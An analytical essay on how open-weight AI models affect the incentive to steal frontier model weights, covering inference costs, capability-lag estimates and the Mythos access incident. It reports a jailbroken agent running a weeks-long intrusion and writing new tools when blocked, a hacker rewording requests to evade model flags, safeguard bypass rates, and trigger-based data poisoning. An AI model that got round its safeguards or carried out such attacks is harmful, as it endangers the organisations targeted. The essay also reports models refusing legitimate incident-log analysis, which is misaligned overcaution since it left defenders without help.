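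Suppose training stays at roughly the level of GPT-4 while labs use 100 times as much inference. Stealing a model would then save the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, and Ord estimates that this cost falls about fourfold every year. The thief would still have to pay for inference, and running the model on the scale of today's leading services would cost far more than the lab had spent on training it. The same chips would also run only a hundredth as many copies. Ord makes the same argument about open-weight models, which are worth less to download if most of the expense is in running them.

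So costly inference lowers the value of both stolen and free models. It could also make them better substitutes for each other. Ord suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. By that rule, a thief could run a free model with about 27 times the inference to match one with ten times the training. That might be cheaper than a break-in, although Ord warns that many ways of using extra inference stop helping after a point.

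In 2026, inference is cheap, at least for hacking. AISI had models attack a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. A full run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are advertised prices, and a thief running its own hardware might pay more. But even at $85 a run, the $10 million budget of an attack at RAND's level 4 would cover more than 100,000 runs. An agency that wants a stolen model for a few hundred important operations won't be deterred by the cost of running it.

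Ord's assumption about training looks doubtful too. UK AISI and CAISI tested models on the same simulated network, with the same limit of 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. Tokens are an imperfect measure of computing, since a larger model uses more computing per token. Still, such a large gap under the same limit suggests that much of the advantage is in the weights, which a thief could steal. Ord did allow that labs might also use inference during training, for example to produce better training data, with effects that would be harder to predict. If a lab pays for that inference once and the benefit ends up in the weights, the weights become more worth stealing.

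The argument is stronger for thieves who need to run a model at large scale. Kimi K3's weights contain 2.8 trillion numbers, and Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips to run it. Hardware would therefore limit a state that wanted to run thousands of copies of a similar model to speed up its own AI research, which Banerjee thinks is the most valuable use. A thief without suitable hardware might prefer a weaker free model, because cloud companies can openly rent out access to a free model but not to a stolen one.

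### Do free models make the break-in cheaper?

In the worked example, cheaper hacking was enough to make a three-month lead worth stealing again. The best evidence that free models can cut the cost of an attack comes from the research institute Epoch AI. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but had not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaws they fixed, then built a web page that could steal a file from anyone who opened it. It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each.

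That is the price of repeating the attack once everything is in place. The researchers had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and earlier tests. They spent about as much trying to attack Chrome, without success. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed.

Safeguards don't seem to make attacks much harder. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in reporting this, but Ament and colleagues met no refusals, and AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models.

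Free models are less reliable than closed ones at the long operations that stealing from a lab would require. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten tries, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven. These tests were easier than a real break-in because the company network had no active defenders, the model started with access to it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

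Real intrusions have begun to look similar, at least against weak targets. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) describes files that the security firm Malbear Labs found on an attacker's unprotected server. An agent running on the model DeepSeek Flash had spent more than two weeks attacking a telecommunications company and 13 organisations that used its data centre. The human operator mostly sent brief messages such as "Go on". When security software blocked one of the agent's tools, the agent wrote another.

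The agent got in through a flaw that Cisco had fixed in August, then used two others that had been public for years. It also reported reaching a database of patient records that still had its default password. Malbear doesn't say whether it checked such claims with the victims. A frontier lab with competent staff should have fixed these weaknesses, so the case is better evidence of what free models can do to badly maintained networks than of what it would cost to rob OpenAI. It is also unclear how much the model's openness contributed. The operator used a prompt of about 78,000 characters to stop the model from refusing, which would have been unnecessary with a copy already trained not to refuse.

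Closed models have helped criminals as well. Uren describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies, even though he was careless and edited his CV on the server he was attacking from. The two models flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and he got around these by rewording his requests. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with a free model on his own computer. If so, the savings from switching to a free model would be limited, because the closed models were already cheap and mostly complied with his requests.

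A downloaded model does offer privacy. An agency that used OpenAI's service to plan a break-in at OpenAI would give the company a record of the plan. The agency could avoid this by running a model on its own machines. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects privately run models to change many parts of criminal hacking at once, with people managing teams of agents that break in, stay hidden and spread.

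Free models probably lower costs most for the thieves least likely to succeed against a lab. A leading intelligence service already has skilled hackers. Its main expenses might be recruiting an employee or copying terabytes of weights without being noticed, and none of these experiments tested either. A criminal gang would save a larger share of its costs. If it had a 1% chance of stealing weights that it could sell for $100 million, it could afford to spend up to $1 million on the attempt, so a fall in the cost from $5 million to $500,000 would make the attempt worthwhile. But the same free models would also reduce what a buyer would pay for the weights.

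### Do defenders gain as much?

Labs use many of the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else, so they benefit when anyone finds and fixes flaws in that software. Z.ai says it used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Baptista and Chen report that the company argues small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools, not only the organisations a closed lab selects.

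However, Fasano and colleagues report that those selected organisations used their early access to Mythos to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The two totals aren't directly comparable, but defenders can evidently use a model widely without the lab publishing its weights.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 offers a better argument for open weights. According to Commey, the company's staff wanted to use AI models to examine more than 17,000 records of what the intruder had done. The commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff then did the job with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the records away from outside companies. Commey says Hugging Face didn't name the models that refused, but James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, identifies them as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus. Hugging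 Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has said that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* called that claim overstated. A frontier lab would need a free model less than Hugging Face did, since it can run its own without the refusals.

Finding a flaw also doesn't protect users until they have the repaired software. Until then, publishing the fix can make attacks easier. In the Firefox experiment, the attacker used the published fixes to work out where to look.

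Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while it strengthened the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Commey has a formula for the chance that a defender with early access to a model puts protection in place before adversaries get an equivalent. With Commey's assumed rates, a two-week head start gives a defender about a 9% chance of being ready in time, while the five months or so between Mythos and GLM-5.3 would give about 55%. This complicates the substitution argument, because a short lead makes a stolen model less valuable but also gives labs and their suppliers less time to repair their software before every attacker has a similar model.

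The attacks of autumn 2026 have not settled which side gains more. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open from April, since GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month and little seemed to have changed. A wave of serious flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stood by his view and said that open models provide balance, but admitted to being "nervous about it". Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance.

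A frontier lab has one advantage over the telecom company and the makers of Firefox. Its best model is usually stronger than anything an outsider can download, and the lab can use that model to search its own systems for flaws before release. The lab loses this advantage if its lead ends or a thief gets the model first.

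## How far behind the frontier are open-weight models?

In the worked example, theft broke even when the stolen model had a four-month lead over open-weight models. Published estimates of the actual lead range from two months, at which the theft would lose money, to ten, at which it would be very profitable. Some of the disagreement is about how good the models are, but much of it comes from the choice of tests and the date from which the lead is measured.

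### Turning test scores into months

The usual method is to take an open model's score, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the months between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already at 60, and this method doesn't show how long an open model would take to reach that score.

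A single test covers few skills, so researchers combine many into one index. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, borrows a method from school exams called item response theory, which estimates the ability of every student and the difficulty of every question together. Here the models are the students. The chance *p* that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

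so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then converts abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. In May 2026, CAISI put the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, level with GPT-5 from August 2025.

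Epoch AI publishes the scores behind its index, so anyone can repeat the calculation. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro appears to be the first closed model to reach that score. It came out five months earlier, on 18 November 2025, and scored 153.5. But GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August, so if Kimi K2.6 had scored two points lower, the lag would have been over eight months. Epoch's error range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3. Some of that error probably affects every model's score in the same direction, but a lag estimated from one model could still easily be wrong by months.

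A thief cares more about the lead time, which is how long a closed model stays ahead after its release. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and it scored 147.3 on Epoch's index. The first open-weight model to beat it seems to have been Kimi K2.5, on 27 January 2026, more than nine months later. (DeepSeek-V3.2 had come within a point in December.) But by date matching, Kimi K2.5 was less than six months behind, because it had also nearly caught up with GPT-5. Open models improve in jumps, and the lag is smallest on the day of a jump. Someone who stole o3 at its release would therefore have kept an advantage for longer than the lag suggests.

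### The estimates so far

Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months in October 2025 and at four by May 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) said the gap had widened slightly. Also in May 2026, CAISI published its estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Two releases that summer narrowed the gap. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In hacking, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. In July 2026, AISI found that open models lagged by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

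Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The model was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but its overall hacking score was less certain than the others because UK AISI and CAISI based it on a single benchmark.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances in hacking in April, and AISI warned that its July result didn't predict whether open models would repeat them. Open models have since done so. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in early November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. The open weights therefore came about five months after the closed model. Neither model completed AISI's hardest simulation,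 and Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model.

| Date | Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General index | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
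| December 2026 | AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, simulated network attacks | About 5 months |

Informal estimates are similar. In June 2026, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, suggested a gap of five to seven months (Figueiredo 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, put it at about six months and thought it had been that size for several years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in a July Anthropic statement that distillation can bring the Chinese frontier within "a few months" of the American one. His estimate includes models that Chinese labs keep closed, so it isn't quite an estimate of the open-weight lag.

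Alexander's "several years" is about right as a summary, since Epoch's general estimate rose by a month while AISI's estimate for hacking fell by two or three months. But particular skills can change quickly even when the average is steady. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description of the successor to GLM-5.2, attributes all of the new model's gains to post-training, the further training that follows the main run. The model's scores on tests of exploiting software flaws more than doubled. Kimi K3.1 Pro is likewise Kimi K3 with more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

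### Why one average misleads

Developers can choose to report the tests on which their models do well. On the tests DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro looked about two months behind the frontier. CAISI, which committed to its tests in advance and included some private ones, found a gap of eight months. Similarly, *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

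The open-weight model GLM-5.2 came closer to the closed model Opus 4.6 on a public test than on a private one. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing faults in software, GLM-5.2 solved 75% of the problems and Opus 4.6 solved 79%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The likely reason is that developers tune their models to public tests, or that the questions end up in the training data, though PortBench may also be harder in ways that favour closed models. Either way, a spy agency's own tasks won't be in a public benchmark, so private tests are probably the better guide to what it would gain from spying on a frontier lab.

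The gap also varies a great deal by subject. These are some of CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Claude Mythos Preview, the leading closed model on several of the tests:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| High-school competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 99% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91% | 93% |
| Harder science problems (FrontierScience) | 75% | 83% |
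| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75% | 90% |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39% | 66% |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | 42% | 80% |

The near-tie in mathematics doesn't show how far apart the models would be on research problems, because both get almost everything right on the test. An index that includes many such tests could understate the gap between the models on the work that a government would steal a model to do.

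Open models also tend to be further behind on long tasks. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking exercises but nearly seven behind on a simulated attack with 32 steps. AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it had few such simulations. It also couldn't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in following the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs, a skill unrelated to hacking.

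General indexes can disagree about which model is ahead. In October, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had beaten OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. The same week, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) placed GPT-6 Astra joint first on Epoch's index. Anyone who relied only on the Artificial Analysis index might conclude that OpenAI had little left to steal. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) later reported that by 11 November, a week after Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, another closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had set a new record on Epoch's index.

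A developer can also weaken an open model in the skill that a thief wants. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. The cuts lowered the free model's score by less than ten points, so they did little to reduce its value as a substitute. If other open developers made deeper cuts, their models could keep up on general indexes while falling behind in hacking.

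### How long do labs hold models before release?

All of these estimates start from the day a closed model was released or announced. A thief inside the lab could copy the weights as soon as training ended, so the lead a thief would gain is longer than the estimates by however long the lab held the model back. The open model's release date needs no such correction, because outsiders can't use the model until its developer publishes the weights.

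Labs rarely disclose when they finish training a model, so there is no reliable figure for the usual delay between training and release. OpenAI's o3 gives a rough idea of the delay. Epoch dates OpenAI's first publication about o3 to 20 December 2024, almost four months before the release. Counting from that date, o3's lead over open models was 13 months rather than nine. OpenAI may have kept improving the model before releasing it, in which case someone who stole it in December would have got a weaker version. But the model must have existed for some time before OpenAI announced it.

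Some models stay unreleased for longer. Epoch's list includes AI co-mathematician, a system that Google DeepMind described in May 2026 but had not released when Epoch compiled the data. A lab might also have models it has never mentioned, which no public comparison could include.

Developers of open models also have delays between launching a model and publishing its weights, but the known ones are short. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 within 11 days of launch and those of Kimi K3.1 Pro within 12. Z.ai's delay with GLM-5.3 was two weeks. Estimates that use an open model's launch date, rather than the date its weights were published, therefore understate a thief's lead by up to about two weeks.

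### How much of the gain is already gone?

Suppose a stolen model would stay ahead of the thief's alternatives for 12 months after its public release if nobody released weights. An equally capable open-weight model that arrives after five months removes seven of those months, or 58% of the advantage, while one that arrives after seven months removes 42%. For hacking, most recent estimates of the lag are between five and seven months, so open-weight models would remove roughly half of what a thief could gain from a newly released model. If the thief also had the model for four months before its release, the advantage would otherwise last 16 months, and a five-month lag would remove seven of them, or 44%.

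Open-weight models answer exam questions in mathematics and science so well that stealing a frontier model for that purpose would gain a spy almost nothing. The same is probably true of much routine programming. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot reported 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Open-weight models probably reduce the value of theft much less for unfamiliar and difficult software work. If the lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks is accurate, they remove between a sixth and a third of the 12-month advantage.

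The gap is hardest to judge in AI research, where Banerjee thinks stolen weights would be worth most. CAISI tests hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so its overall figures don't measure AI research directly. Its closest test is probably PortBench, since AI research involves a lot of unfamiliar programming. GLM-5.2 scored about half as high as Mythos Preview on that test. A lab would also have good reason to use its strongest model for its own research before selling it, which would make its lead in AI research longer than any public test could show.

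## Does theft move to the models that labs hold back?

According to the displacement argument, if anyone can download a model about five months behind the best, a thief gains more by stealing a newer one, and the most by stealing one its developer hasn't released. People who make this argument can still agree that free models have made some thefts pointless.

*The Hidden AI Frontier* (Acharya and Delaney, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that a country that waits for a public release before stealing a model will remain a follower, and that to reach the leading edge it would have to steal internal models "hot off the GPU racks". When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, for example, it already had another model that had performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and it was not going to release that model for months.

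An opinion article in The Cipher Brief likewise predicts that internal models will become attractive targets as China closes the gap with the United States. Some of these models are products that a lab is still testing, and others are specialised tools that it builds for its own research and may never sell.

### What an unreleased model offers a thief

The most valuable model to steal would be one that speeds up AI research. Banerjee gives the example of a model that makes research five times as fast. In six months, a lab with that model would make as much progress as it would have made in 30 months without it. A rival without the model would make only six months' progress and end up two years further behind. If the rival stole the model at the start and had similar hardware, it would keep pace with the lab.

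On these figures, the theft keeps the rival from falling behind, but the rival would need something more to overtake the lab. For China, Acharya and Delaney suggest, that might be its superior energy infrastructure and its willingness to build on a large scale.

Free models would be a poor alternative to such a model. Their developers would still be working at the old pace, so they would need 25 months to match five months of the lab's accelerated progress. The lab's lead would grow just when theft had become most valuable. The fivefold figure is invented, and a smaller speed-up would widen the lead less.

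Internal models may also contain more secrets than public ones. Google's engineers use an internal coding assistant trained on the company's proprietary data. It might fall under Banerjee's exception for models that a thief could question about the lab's methods because they were trained on internal documents.

Hacking ability could matter more to a spy agency than research. A new model may find flaws that nobody has repaired because no earlier tool could find them. Acharya and Delaney want labs to use the months before release as an "adaptation buffer", when security firms use the new model to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything similar. A thief who took the model early in those months could attack before the repairs were finished.

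The Cipher Brief also says that if a large stolen model is too expensive to run, the thief could use it to train smaller, cheaper ones, much as DeepSeek transferred the reasoning ability of its R1 model to smaller models. With the weights on its own machines, the thief could collect as many outputs for this training as its hardware allowed.

A government might also steal a model simply to find out what it can do. The same article warns that Chinese hackers could come to know more about America's most advanced models than American security officials do.

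### Lohn on China's motives

Andrew Lohn leads a team that studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. On 30 April 2026, he testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) said that China's motives for stealing AI had been "limited" until recently, but that this was changing.

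One reason was that the leading models had begun to give a tactical advantage, especially in hacking. In 2025 the AI company XBow had topped a ranking of people and firms that find software flaws for rewards. Another reason was that Anthropic had decided that month to withhold Mythos from the public. Lohn said that since China couldn't try the model, it would have to steal Mythos to learn what the model could do. AI companies also held a backlog of thousands of newly discovered flaws, which made the companies even more enticing targets.

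As free models improve, stealing a model for its hacking ability becomes less valuable, but Beijing still can't learn from them what Mythos can do. The backlog of software flaws is worth stealing until the software's owners fix them, however good free models become, and a thief could take the list without stealing the weights. Lohn may overstate the need to steal a model to judge its abilities, since spies have easier ways to learn about them.

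Lohn then warned against assuming that China and America have the same goals. In his account, American companies are racing to build the most capable AI regardless of cost, hoping for systems that can replace much of the workforce and improve themselves, while China is racing to get its models widely used. Chinese companies give away models that are cheap to develop and good enough for many purposes, which takes business from American suppliers and weakens the influence America gains from supplying the world.

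Lohn pointed out that China declines to use some American technology. American AI companies block access from China, but China's own internet controls also block their services. The US had loosened its chip export restrictions late in 2025, yet Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had just told the Senate that China hadn't bought any of the newly permitted chips. Lohn thought the Chinese government might fear depending on technology that another country could cut off in a crisis.

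It might also fear what a foreign developer had hidden in a model. Researchers had shown that as few as 250 documents in the training data can make a model behave differently when it receives a certain input. Leaked Anthropic code had contained a routine for poisoning models trained to copy the company's product. This should worry a thief as well as a customer, because stolen weights include anything the developer planted in them.

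Lohn concluded that China's incentives were "mixed". China was still acquiring American technology by recruiting or coercing researchers, smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips and, according to all three leading American labs, training models on the outputs of theirs. Lohn said theft could both help Chinese industry and undermine American markets and influence.

If Lohn is right about the race for reach, Chinese companies need the newest model less than the displacement argument suggests. A company that wants its free model on millions of computers might gain more from learning to train it cheaply. But an intelligence service could still want Mythos for a few operations, even if China's AI industry concentrated on cheap models.

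Know-how may also be getting easier to steal. Lohn's example is the machines that print the most advanced chips. Stolen designs aren't enough to keep one running, because engineers carry decades of experience in their heads. As companies reorganise their work around AI agents, they put more of this experience into files that the agents can read and hackers can copy. Labs that use agents for their own research are presumably doing the same. When a lab releases a model's weights, some thieves might therefore turn to these files instead of the weights it holds back.

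China might also gain less from theft if it has unreleased models that are better than those it has published. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that it was quite possible the Chinese privately had models that were "really, really good". He was warning against American complacency, and the remark is speculation.

### What happened to Mythos

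Mythos seems a good test of the displacement argument. It was well ahead of free models at hacking when Anthropic announced it in April 2026, and most people couldn't use it. Outsiders reportedly gained access to it on the first day.

They belonged to a private online forum, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. The Next Web reported that the forum was a Discord channel for gathering information about unreleased models, and that the group apparently guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic had named others. Fortune (2026) adds that one member was a contractor for Anthropic, and that the clues about the address came from data hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group used Mythos regularly, though reportedly not for hacking.

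Bloomberg's evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic initially confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. Cal-CSIC, California's state cybersecurity centre, later wrote in *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) that Anthropic had reported revoking the access. So there is good evidence that outsiders used the model, but the details of how they got in come mainly from Bloomberg.

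The claim that a China-linked group also had access is much weaker. It emerged after the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the version with safeguards that Anthropic had released to the public that week. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to switch off both models for everyone to comply. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

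Officials and Anthropic gave different accounts of the reason for the order. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific explanation. It believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, also cited a jailbreak, but alleged that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix it.

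*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti couldn't establish which group, how it got in or how the White House found out. Anthropic said officials hadn't raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

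The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* summarises a Washington Post account that may describe the same suspicion. Two anonymous White House officials said Anthropic had submitted a list of 111 organisations for early access and then added 50 more without promptly telling the government. Officials checking the additions reportedly found a Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of links with China. South Korea's three main operators denied involvement. If this is the case Albergotti heard about, Anthropic had chosen to give the suspected user access.

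The forecasting firm FutureSearch estimated a roughly 20% chance that a China-linked organisation had meaningful access to the model. It thought a South Korean partner had almost certainly used the model but doubted that this partner counted as China-linked. FutureSearch based its estimate on public evidence alone.

The order doesn't settle the matter. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the order cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China, but it covered foreigners from every country and didn't explain which of those uses the models made possible. The government lifted the controls at the end of June, and Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Lutnick had confirmed the change.

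### Using a model without having it

None of these reports describes anyone copying Mythos's weights. Someone who uses a model over the internet sends prompts and receives answers but, as Harvard Law Review points out, never sees the weights, architecture or source code. This caused a legal difficulty for the Commerce Department because, according to Lawfare, export controls haven't traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. The department could argue that distillation makes using a model as good as possessing it. Harvard Law Review questions this argument because the rules already exclude a program's machine-readable form, even though a determined engineer can reverse-engineer the original code from it.

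Access is still useful to spies. They could use it to answer Lohn's question about what Mythos can do, and it might also help them find flaws in a target's software. But Anthropic can filter requests, keep records and end the access. It cut off the forum's members in April and everyone in June. It could not have cut off a thief running the weights on a private server.

Access is probably also much easier to steal than weights. The forum's members seem to have needed a contractor's login and a good guess, whereas someone stealing the weights would have to copy terabytes of data out of a guarded system. Withholding a model may therefore provoke many more attempts to use it without permission than to steal its weights.

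The clearest attempt since then to reach an unreleased model was of this kind. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial companies. The criminal tricked one AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its passwords for AI services, then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. The criminal tried more than a dozen routes, and Anthropic says they all failed.

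This shows that at least one criminal was prepared to work hard to get an unreleased model. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the criminal had lost interest in older models because free ones had become good enough.

### Did open release cause the shift?

The newest model might be the best target even if nobody had ever published any weights, because the reasons given for stealing it would still apply. Acharya and Delaney base their case on training costs, chip restrictions and the value of automated research. Lohn points to hacking ability, secrecy and the backlog of flaws.

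Open release moves theft to the models that labs hold back only if the thief would otherwise have stolen something else. Suppose, using invented figures, that a spy agency has one team, which can spend $30 million trying to steal either a released closed model or an unreleased one. The unreleased model is worth twice as much but is harder to steal. Then someone publishes a free model that provides $250 million of the value the agency would get from either.

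| | Released closed model | Unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 30% | 10% |
| Value with no free model | $300m | $600m |
| Expected value with no free model | $90m | $60m |
| Added value once the free model exists | $50m | $350m |
| Expected value once the free model exists | $15m | $35m |

In this case, open release does move the theft to the unreleased model. The agency would otherwise go after the released model, but that model is no longer worth the $30 million once a free one is available.

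If both models were equally easy to steal, the agency would have chosen the unreleased one from the start, and the free model would have changed only how much the agency gained from the theft. Whether unreleased models are harder to steal is uncertain. A lab has to run a released model on enough machines to serve customers, while it can keep an unreleased one in fewer places. But researchers frequently modify a model during development, so more staff have a reason to handle it.

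The result also depends on the agency having only one team. With two, it would have attacked both models before the free release and only the unreleased one afterwards, so the release would prevent one theft without causing another. The strongest states can mount many large operations a year, so they may not need to choose between targets. But even they may have few specialists who understand how AI labs work, and a smaller country might have to choose.

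### Would there be less theft overall?

In the example, the agency's expected profit falls from $60 million to $5 million. If an attempt cost $40 million, the agency would give up once the free model appeared. Free models can therefore reduce the total amount of theft while shifting some of the remaining theft to the models that labs hold back.

Fewer successful thefts wouldn't necessarily mean less damage. When the agency switches targets, its chance of success drops from 30% to 10%, but the chance that it steals the unreleased model rises from zero to 10%. A government that cared mainly about protecting the unreleased model would be worse off.

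No public figures show whether theft of weights has gone up or down, because there are no confirmed cases. Distillation campaigns are some indirect evidence of what rival companies want. Anthropic says it has disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February 2026, all aimed at generally available models. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. It had seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

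Several of these labs publish near-frontier models themselves, so having good free models evidently didn't end their interest in closed models already on sale. Ease of access also affected which models they targeted. According to Anthropic, staff at Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, tried to extract hacking skills from Fable and gave up when its safeguards made the results worse. They switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

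Zhipu's choice suggests that better protection can move theft towards less valuable models, the opposite of what the displacement argument predicts. The evidence is limited because Anthropic is describing its competitors and can count only the campaigns it detects. Nobody can distil a model they can't query, so a state that wanted Mythos's weights would have used other methods, and its attempt wouldn't appear in these figures.

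Unreleased models also do not always remain few and closely guarded. If the Washington Post's figures are right, Anthropic had put 161 organisations on its list for early access to Mythos. Those partners could use the model without holding its weights, but every partner and contractor adds another account that an intruder could steal.

### Would releasing sooner shrink the prize?

A lab could offer a new model to customers sooner, which would give spies less reason to steal it just to see what it can do. Anthropic partly did this with Fable 5. But Fable was a version of Mythos with guardrails against hacking, so someone who wanted the hacking ability still had a reason to steal Mythos. Selling access also makes distillation possible.

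Publishing a model's weights would remove the reason to steal that model, but not the reason to steal its successor. Early release of a model that speeds up research would also be against the lab's interests. Acharya and Delaney ask why a company would release an automated researcher that could help its competitors catch up.

Without early access, defenders would also have less time to fix flaws. Lohn believes that withholding Mythos gave China another motive for theft, yet he recommends more early access of the kind Anthropic gave its partners. He also suggests that people who find large numbers of flaws may need to give software makers longer than the customary 90 days before publishing them. He evidently thinks the head start for defenders is worth the added motive for theft.

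In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), an anonymous security researcher described using frontier models to track how abilities such as persuasion and finding flaws were developing. The researcher worried that, as Chinese models improved, limits on the best American models would leave defenders less able to anticipate what was coming.

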